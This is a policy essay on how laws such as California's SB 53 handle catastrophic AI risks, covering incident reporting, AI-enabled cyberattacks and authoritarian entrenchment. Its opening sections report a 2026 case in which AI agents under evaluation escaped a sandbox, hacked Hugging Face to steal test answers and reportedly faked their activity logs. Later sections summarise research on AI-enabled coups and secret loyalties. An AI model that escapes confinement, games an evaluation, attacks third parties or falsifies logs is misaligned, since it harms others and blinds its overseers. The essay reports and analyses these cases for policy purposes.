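SB 53 requires a state department to review every year how the law defines the models and companies it regulates, and to favour definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. The review does not cover the definition of a catastrophe.

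### The hack that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the American wording within months. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, using a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Its agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

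*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no duty to report any of this in California, New York (whose law was not in force) or Illinois. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

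Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the model might meet parts of this test but probably not all of it. At the time, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Mission Local later reported that an outside investigation by METR had found the agents faking parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that there was deception. Whether the hack showed a material increase in catastrophic risk is still open to dispute.

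California officials interpreted the law narrowly. At a hearing on 10 August, before METR's findings appeared, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but in this incident AI agents escaped confinement and attacked another company without instructions, which is close to what the legislature said it feared.

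The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, and in November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

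Arnold and Llerena point out that the government would learn little it did not already know from a law that requires reports only after mass casualties. They would use broader definitions for lighter duties. A short incident report takes little work, so it should cover unexpected behaviour, security failures and signs of dangerous new abilities, whether or not anyone is hurt. Legislators could keep the narrow definition for more demanding requirements.

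This is persuasive because most arguments for narrowness concern penalties and heavy compliance costs, and a two-page report involves little of either. Officials would still have to read the reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report many less urgent incidents together at regular intervals. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) regards SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

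Wider reporting would help mostly with attacks and accidents, because a regime that entrenches itself gradually may never produce an incident for a developer to report. To address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, New York's new office may be able to require more information by rule, while California's legislature would have to amend the statute.

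## Why do AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure resist regulation even after they begin?

In the autumn of 2026, security agencies in several countries reported that attackers were using AI agents against governments and infrastructure operators. Regulators now have incidents to study, which they lack for most catastrophic risks from AI. But they still have no example of the outcome they fear most, a long failure that spreads from one essential system to others. The attacks that have happened are also hard to count and explain.

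### What officials reported

On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, though experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The increase had apparently been under way for about two months before officials could confirm it.

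American agencies have not said how many attacks there have been in total. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. According to Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026), a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October "across multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement", as quoted in Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). This definition of infrastructure is broad, and the warning does not show that attackers had gained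 control of a power station.

The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that the FBI named no victims and that CISA did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Attempts can far outnumber break-ins. The security company CrowdStrike found that one China-based group targeted more than 200 organisations in October but planted malicious software at only nine.

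Japan has better figures because companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September. The daily rate therefore rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

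These figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they may understate the problem. But a single break-in at a cloud provider can lead many customers to file reports, so attacks may have risen less than reports. The regulator counted leaks of personal data, not interruptions to power or water, and Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

None of these officials described a prolonged, cascading failure. The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

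### Intruders who wait

An attack on infrastructure can begin years before anyone notices any harm. In February 2024, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group's targets did not fit ordinary spying and that it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis or war. China denies involvement.

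The utilities kept working during those years, so customers had no injury to sue over, and an official who judged security by the number of blackouts would have found nothing wrong. Even after investigators discover such a group, they cannot easily prove that they have removed it from every network.

Nobody has shown that Volt Typhoon depended on AI, so the case is evidence about delay rather than about what AI adds. But it suggests that the incidents agencies saw in 2026 are an unrepresentative sample, because a patient intruder could go undetected and be missing from every count. The NCSC says that the AI tools now in use are noisy and so easy to detect, but that future ones may be designed for stealth.

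### Outages without an attacker

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a communications fault grounded aircraft for hours. Many people suspected an attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.

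AI may still have played an indirect part. AI tools are finding software flaws quickly, organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers strike, and a rushed fix can break the system it was meant to protect. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching, although Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage. If a rushed patch disables a hospital's systems, a regulator would struggle to decide which company to hold responsible, because there was no attack and no AI model malfunctioned. This is a small-scale version of the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes.

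Real attacks happened in the same month, including a breach of an unclassified CIA system and a security incident reported by the Department of Agriculture. A failed update and an attack can look alike from outside, and establishing who was responsible takes time. After the NotPetya attack of June 2017, the American and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame the Russian military. A regulator who must identify the culprit before acting could wait as long, but acting on the first suspicion may punish a company for somebody else's mistake.

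### How much AI adds

Even after investigators confirm an attack, they still have to work out what difference AI made. The NCSC says the new tools exploit no new weaknesses and offer typical attackers nothing they could not already obtain. CISA agrees that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the methods. The FBI puts more emphasis on who can now attack, saying that ARTEX, the most prominent of these tools, allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets at once. These assessments are compatible because a tool that only saves an expert time may give a beginner abilities that would have taken years to learn.

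Companies that help victims recover told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Suppose one of them handled 100 breaches last autumn and 160 this autumn. The extra 60 do not measure the effect of AI, because ordinary crime might have grown anyway, some attackers who used AI would have succeeded without it, and the company may have been asked to investigate intrusions that victims would once have missed. But to justify a rule for AI developers, a regulator needs to know how much of the harm comes from AI, which is the marginal risk that Bommasani and colleagues want governments to measure.

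In the campaigns documented so far, humans chose the targets and oversaw the work, so SB 53's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks probably doesn't cover those attacks.

### Why companies keep quiet

Private companies run most American critical infrastructure. A company that reports an intrusion may face lawsuits, an investigation and the loss of customers, while much of the benefit goes to other companies that receive a warning. The FBI spent months inside the systems of the ransomware gang Hive, and said in January 2023 that only about a fifth of the gang's victims had contacted law enforcement.

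US governments have mostly tried to encourage reporting. A 2015 law protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew it for another ten years (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). On 7 December, the White House told regulators to find more ways to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026).

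The SolarWinds espionage campaign and the ransomware attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline showed how little the government knew about attacks on private networks. In 2022, Congress decided that encouraging operators to report attacks was not enough and passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act requires operators to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But these duties start only when CISA's rule takes effect. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) and Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) describe the rule's slow progress.

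| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for a final rule |
| July 2026 | CISA expects to finish by September |
| 1 October 2026 | The final draft goes to the White House for review |
| 10 November 2026 | The review is still pending |

More than four and a half years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026.

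Congress acted after publicly known attacks, so doubt about the threat explains little of this delay. Companies objected to how many organisations the rule would cover, how much they would have to report and the overlap with other reporting duties, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into that overlap (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). A shutdown at CISA's parent department disrupted the schedule, and in September CISA was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, as Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

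The companies' objections have some force. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposal would cover more than 316,000 organisations and cost about $2.6 billion over 11 years, or $236 million a year. Ignoring discounting, the rule would break even if it prevented one $10 billion loss every 42 years. That seems achievable, but a report prevents a loss only if officials can warn other organisations in time. Microsoft found that one group sometimes gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not protect that organisation, though it could protect later targets in a campaign lasting weeks. The rule would also give the United States data closer to Japan's monthly figures.

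### Tools that defenders need too

Banning the attackers' software would also take it away from people who protect networks. Security teams developed these tools for red teaming, in which they attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI was helping companies find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, an operating system used on servers worldwide, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

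David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Even so, a ban would mostly restrain law-abiding users.

Regulators also cannot recall software that people have already copied. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the website where its developers had shared it, on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control panels between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it shows that ARTEX kept spreading after the original was taken down.

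Open-weight AI models present the same difficulty because their developers publish the numerical values that determine how a model works, so anyone can download one and run it privately. The NCSC says "cheap, capable open models" are one reason these attacks cost so little, along with illegal resale of access to other models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or withdraw the model within hours, but neither developers nor governments have that control over copies on other people's computers.

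### Findings that officials cannot discuss

Regulators usually win support for a rule by publishing the evidence for it, but describing an unfixed weakness can help attackers. Banks, utilities and hospitals rely on encryption, and replacing it across a large organisation can take years. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their recent findings about weaknesses in cryptography. They had already told the US government, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged organisations to move to stronger encryption sooner.

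Outsiders cannot check whether the reassurance or the urgency is justified. They could check a separate set of results about newer encryption methods intended to resist quantum computers, because Anthropic published those results on 30 November. A panel of cryptographers examined the papers and concluded that the new attack did not break the US standards, though the panel expected the attack to improve.

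The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy allows time to replace vulnerable systems but does not remove the danger. A legislature would also have to decide whether to pay for that replacement without seeing the main evidence.

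### What a long outage would cost

NotPetya is usually considered the most expensive cyberattack on record. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system. They estimated that it would cost the world between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years, depending on its severity. The average across three levels of severity was $3.5 trillion, about 350 times the estimate for NotPetya. The wide range helps explain why insurers limit this kind of cover.

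The comparison is imprecise because the NotPetya figure is an estimate of damage that occurred, while the Lloyd's figures are for economic output lost in a hypothetical event. Even $16 trillion would be only around 3% of the world's output over five years, so the scenario is a catastrophe that people could recover from.

Much of the uncertainty is about how long an outage would last. Hospitals, telephone networks and waterworks have backup power for hours or days, and losses grow faster once it runs out. Suppose a regional blackout costs $2 billion a day for the first four days and $6 billion a day after that. A two-week blackout would then cost $68 billion, eight and a half times the $8 billion cost of a four-day blackout, though it would last only three and a half times as long.

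An earlier Lloyd's and Cambridge study, *Business Blackout* (2015), describes a hypothetical attack on the power supply of the north-eastern United States. In its scenarios, restoring most of the power took between about two and four weeks, and the estimated loss ranged from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The longest scenario also assumed damage to more generators, so the difference in losses is not due to duration alone.

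Damage from an attack can also take longer to repair than the same physical damage from a storm. After a storm, engineers can reconnect each line as soon as they have mended it, but after an attack they must also make sure that the intruder cannot switch it off again. Recovery time therefore depends on spare equipment, trained crews and what the attacker still controls, and a regulator can inspect only the first two in advance.

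### Would ordinary security be enough?

Some of the officials who warned about these attacks also gave the best reason to doubt that governments need new AI rules to deal with them. The NCSC says that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. CISA also recommends familiar measures: installing updates promptly, strengthening sign-in checks, keeping unnecessary systems off the internet and rehearsing the response to a break-in. On this view, governments should make operators meet basic security standards, which would work against human attackers as well as AI and would not depend on forecasts of how capable AI will become.

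This is a convincing account of the 2026 attacks because both agencies had direct knowledge of the incidents they described. But familiar advice is sometimes hard to follow, because some industrial equipment is old and has to run continuously, and the November outages showed that hurried updates carry their own risks. Horne complained that organisations had tolerated known weaknesses for far too long, which suggests that advice alone has not worked.

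The number of attacks also matters. If an operator blocks 95% of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000, the operator must block 99.5% to keep successful attacks at 50. Defences that were adequate against human attackers may therefore need to improve even if every attack uses an old method.

The agencies' reassurance may not last either. In December the NCSC warned in a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier models was changing the risk for every organisation. Basic standards would still reduce the harm from most attackers, however much AI turns out to help them. They would do less against a group like Volt Typhoon, which has a government's resources and may have entered the network before the standards took effect.

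## What makes the entrenchment of authoritarian rule hard to regulate?

When people fear that a regime is entrenching itself, the government they would ask for help is often that same regime, whereas a power company under attack can usually ask its government for help. Nobody has seen AI make a regime permanent, so the case for worrying about it rests on proposed mechanisms and on evidence from dictatorships that could still fall.

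### What rulers need from other people

Watching a population used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million, roughly one watcher for every 60 residents. Software that recognises faces and number plates can do much of this work at far lower cost. A March 2026 study, reported in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria alone had spent over $470 million, about $2 per resident. A government therefore doesn't need to be rich to buy these systems, though the spending isn't evidence that the systems work.

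Rulers need people to obey them. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments respond to their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. It compares a future AI-run state to today's rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to taxpayers. If AI did most of the work and operated the weapons, and taxes on its profits funded the state, any government could be in that position.

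AI could also make it easier to control what people know. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts discuss China, which blocks ChatGPT and requires the chatbots it allows to censor their answers. Roberts compares reliance on a few AI models to the time before cable television, when most people got their information from a handful of channels that were easy to co-opt. Pan asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall, and it deleted the conversation when Mao Zedong came up.

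Automated obedience, in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials who carry out a regime's orders, would be the largest break with the past. Regimes have used spying and censorship for centuries, but they have always needed people to do the work. Automated obedience is also the mechanism with the least evidence so far, since no government has yet replaced most of its soldiers and officials.

### A coup or a slow loss of control

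*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people then deploy. A few people with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan, hack and design weapons while their opponents had nothing comparable.

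Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could happen without anyone plotting it. An agency replaces officials because software is cheaper, and an army automates because a rival army has done so. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but together these decisions make the state less dependent on its citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, this could end in catastrophe without any decisive event. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

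*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and this one for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because AI companies need chips, electricity, investors and paying customers, and a society in which most people had lost their incomes might not be able to supply them. People who lost their jobs could also still vote, at least for a time. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies which profit from automation could spend part of the profit on influencing voters and legislators. Their argument explains well why existing checks might weaken, but it is less convincing as a prediction that all of them will fail.

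An auditor who suspected a coup could inspect a military AI system for hidden loyalties before the army used it, but gradual disempowerment may not involve anything hidden for an auditor to find.

### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

The most detailed evidence on AI and political control comes from Chinese local governments. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 news-based records of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with almost three million government purchasing contracts, including about 28,000 between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

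A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies) in a prefecture, a unit of local government, led the police there to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Police forces that had bought the technology hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits took desk jobs. This is a small example of a state coming to need fewer people to keep order.

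It was harder to establish whether the technology worked, because the places that buy the most of it are often those that expect the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police cannot influence. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, some local weather conditions made unrest more likely in a prefecture too. The researchers tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

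When police bought one standard deviation more AI, the effect of the weather fell by about a quarter, or by about half if they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that police use mattered more than having a modern local government in general. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about a half.

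The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after receiving its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other.

The study covers local unrest over seven years and does not measure how likely the Chinese regime is to fall. The Communist Party had already ruled for 65 years when the unrest data began, and it stayed in power throughout, so the data cannot show whether AI prevented a collapse. Beraja and colleagues caution that their results do not mean China's stability rests mainly on AI.

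### Why people still protest

Other researchers doubt that the technology gives rulers as much control as they hope. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, which found that public dissent kept rising as digital surveillance expanded. This is consistent with the study of local governments, since protests in a city could rise from 100 to 120 in a year when they would have reached 150 without the technology.

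Carrozza and colleagues are more worried about countries that are only now becoming authoritarian. China built its digital controls on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police that took decades to develop. A government without such a network can now buy a ready-made surveillance package. Once officials link it to a national identity database, it may be hard to remove, even after voters replace the government that bought it.

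*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI is much better at recognising a known suspect than at picking out unknown dissidents from a whole population. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and is right 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can either pursue everyone flagged, which wastes their time and makes enemies, or raise the threshold for an alert and miss some of the ten.

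Better technology could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say it cannot. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for officers to check. A brutal government may also not mind arresting the innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they argue that people adapt by wearing masks, using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Yang adds in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that frightened citizens hide their opinions, so more repression leaves less useful information for training AI.

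Anastasopoulos and Lian's most striking case is Iran, where the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. In January 2026, millions of people still protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. The protests are good evidence that surveillance alone did not keep people at home. But the regime also survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot. If machines could do the shooting, a regime would no longer depend on that willingness, and evidence about cameras cannot show how long such a regime would last.

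### A number nobody has observed

In a book chapter that he quotes in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the totalitarian regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died.

Caplan's answer is that successors may not share the founder's convictions, especially if they have seen how people live in freer countries. A regime could shut out foreign influence, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore most feared technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

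If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending each year, it lasts 1/*h* years on average, and its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>t</sup>.

| Yearly chance of ending | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 95% | 61% |

If AI reduced an authoritarian regime's yearly chance of collapse from 5% to 0.5%, the harm would last ten times as long on average, but the change would be hard to detect. A regime has a 36% chance of surviving its first 20 years at the 5% rate and a 90% chance at the 0.5% rate, so surviving that long would be only weak evidence of the lower rate. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%, researchers would need about 600 years of rule without a collapse. Even with ten similar regimes to study,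 each would have to survive for 60 years, and by then the finding would be of little use to the people living under them.

Uncertainty about the regime's annual chance of ending also makes the expected harm larger. Someone who thinks 5% and 0.5% equally likely should expect the regime to last 110 years, the average of 20 and 200. Averaging the two rates first gives 2.75%, which leads to an incorrect estimate of about 36 years.

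A real regime's risk of falling would vary over time, and Caplan's argument implies that it jumps when a leader dies. Suppose a regime is in danger only at each succession, once every 25 years, and has a 50% chance of falling each time. It would last 50 years on average. If AI administrators kept the state running smoothly through each succession and cut that chance to 5%, the average would be 500 years.

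A regime that faces a constant yearly risk of falling, however small, will eventually fall. To be permanent, it has to keep reducing that risk. If the risk starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 4.5%, then 4.05% and so on, the regime has about a 60% chance of never falling. Yet its chance of surviving the first five years is 81%, compared with 77% for a regime whose risk stays at 5%. While opponents could still act, they would have almost no statistical way to tell a regime that will last about 20 years from one that will probably last forever.

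Beraja and colleagues found a loop in which spending on repression funds better surveillance, which is one reason a regime's risk of losing power might keep shrinking. But nobody has measured the loop's effect on a government's survival. In another post on Bet On It, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he acknowledged that this involved guesswork.

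### Lawful steps and disputed labels

Most laws that regulators enforce apply to an event or a prohibited act, and entrenchment may involve neither. For example, a city might install cameras to find missing children, a tax office might link its records to the police database, and parliament might expand the list of crimes for which officers may search the database. Each measure has a plausible purpose and may pass by a proper vote.

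Governments can also find new uses for a tool after people have accepted it. During the pandemic, China gave residents a health code on their phones, and a red code could confine them to their homes. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest about their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. A regulator reviewing the system beforehand as a public-health measure would have had little reason to object.

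A government can openly put a technology to a new use. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Critics argued that this would breach European law, but the government had the parliamentary majority to pass it. A very large crowd marched through Budapest that June despite the ban.

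People disagree about which governments are authoritarian. In 2021 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy". Freedom House, an American organisation, lowered India's rating from free to partly free but still counted it as an electoral democracy. The Indian government rejected both judgements. A rule that took effect when a country became authoritarian would require an official to settle this kind of dispute, and that official would probably work for the government being judged.

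### When the regulator is the suspect

Most regulation is designed for the state to enforce against somebody else. A government that wants to entrench itself can choose who runs the regulator, cut its budget, classify the evidence or change the law. It can also keep the regulator in place and direct investigators towards its opponents' use of AI and away from the government's own.

National-security exemptions make authoritarian rule easier to entrench. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor uses them. The exemption exists because intelligence agencies cannot publish their methods and because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. It is limited to exclusive uses, so a system that police also use for ordinary crime remains subject to the act. In 2020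 the EU's highest court held, in a dispute over telephone and internet records, that a government could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But people cannot challenge how a government has classified a system unless they know the system exists.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence at all. The treaty also requires governments to prevent AI from undermining the separation of powers and the independence of judges, which describes the danger of entrenchment better than most AI laws do. But it relies largely on each government to supervise itself and creates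 no court to hear complaints. California's SB 53 has a gap comparable to the treaty's national security exemption, since its definition of catastrophe excludes lawful federal activity.

Existing international courts can rule against a state, but with limited effect. In 2019 the Moscow underground's surveillance system helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that the use of facial recognition against him had violated his right to privacy, but Russia had left the court's jurisdiction the year before. The judgment may restrain governments that still accept the court's authority, but a regime close to entrenching itself can leave, as Russia did.

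### Partial substitutes

Since governments can rarely prohibit entrenchment as such, some prohibit particular tools. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
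- inferring a person's political opinions or religion from biometric data such as their face.

The act also allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

These bans avoid several of the difficulties above. A court can decide whether officials used a prohibited system without judging whether the government is authoritarian or predicting how long it will last. Because the act is EU law, a national government also cannot repeal it alone. But the bans have exceptions, and they do not prohibit police from searching recorded footage after a demonstration. The act also lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined, so a government can protect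 its own agencies from the fines that companies face.

Legislators can also control what the state buys. In 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition and required city departments to get the elected board's approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. Such a rule forces a public decision while it is still easy to refuse. But the rule may not last. In March 2024 the city's voters approved a measure that lets police try new surveillance tools for a year before seeking the board's approval.

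Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, but officials find ways around them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain extended records of where a person's mobile phone has been. Federal agencies have since bought similar location data from commercial brokers without warrants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose building constitutional limits into the technology by requiring military and government AI systems to refuse illegal orders and by preventing any one person from controlling them all. These limits could replace some of the restraint that human soldiers now provide if outsiders could verify them, but a government planning a coup would have a strong reason to refuse inspection.

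### The case for ordinary democratic safeguards

Sceptics can accept all these obstacles and still doubt that entrenchment calls for special AI rules. They can argue that regimes fall because they lose wars, run out of money or have leaders who turn on each other, and that a camera network does little to prevent any of these. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem somewhat below the organisation's most urgent ones because the path to such a regime "involves multiple unlikely steps".

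AI may also help a regime's opponents. Pan told Truex that no new technology inherently favours either governments or citizens. Observers once called social media a liberation technology, and both protesters and governments learned to use it. Roberts expects AI to follow the same pattern, with activists and officials continually adapting to one another. If they are right, the best protection may be the safeguards that already protect people from dictators, including independent courts, a free press and elections that governments can lose. These safeguards do not depend on forecasts about technology and are valuable even if AI never makes a regime more durable.

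Caplan warned on Bet On It that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government, and so lead to totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. A milder version of this objection applies to national AI rules. An agency that can decide who may develop powerful AI could refuse permission to the government's critics. If it let only a few approved companies work with the state, it could also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Anyone who proposes such an agency to reduce the risk of extinction should therefore weigh that benefit against the added risk of entrenchment.

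Ordinary safeguards also depend on people. A court order restrains a president only if officials carry it out, and a stolen election can fail because soldiers refuse to clear protesters from the streets. Countries that automate those jobs could lose much of this protection without changing their constitutions. This supports narrow rules about which public jobs AI may take over, starting with those in which a person's refusal has stopped an abuse of power.

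## Which rules can work before the harm is seen?

A rule that keeps people in those jobs would have to take effect before a government tried to abuse the machines that might replace them. Governments have occasionally acted this early against other dangers, with mixed results.

### Four precedents

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The gases last for decades, so if regulators had waited to count skin cancers, the damage would have continued for decades after they acted. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. In September 1987, before researchers had settled what was causing the Antarctic loss, two dozen countries signed the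 Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

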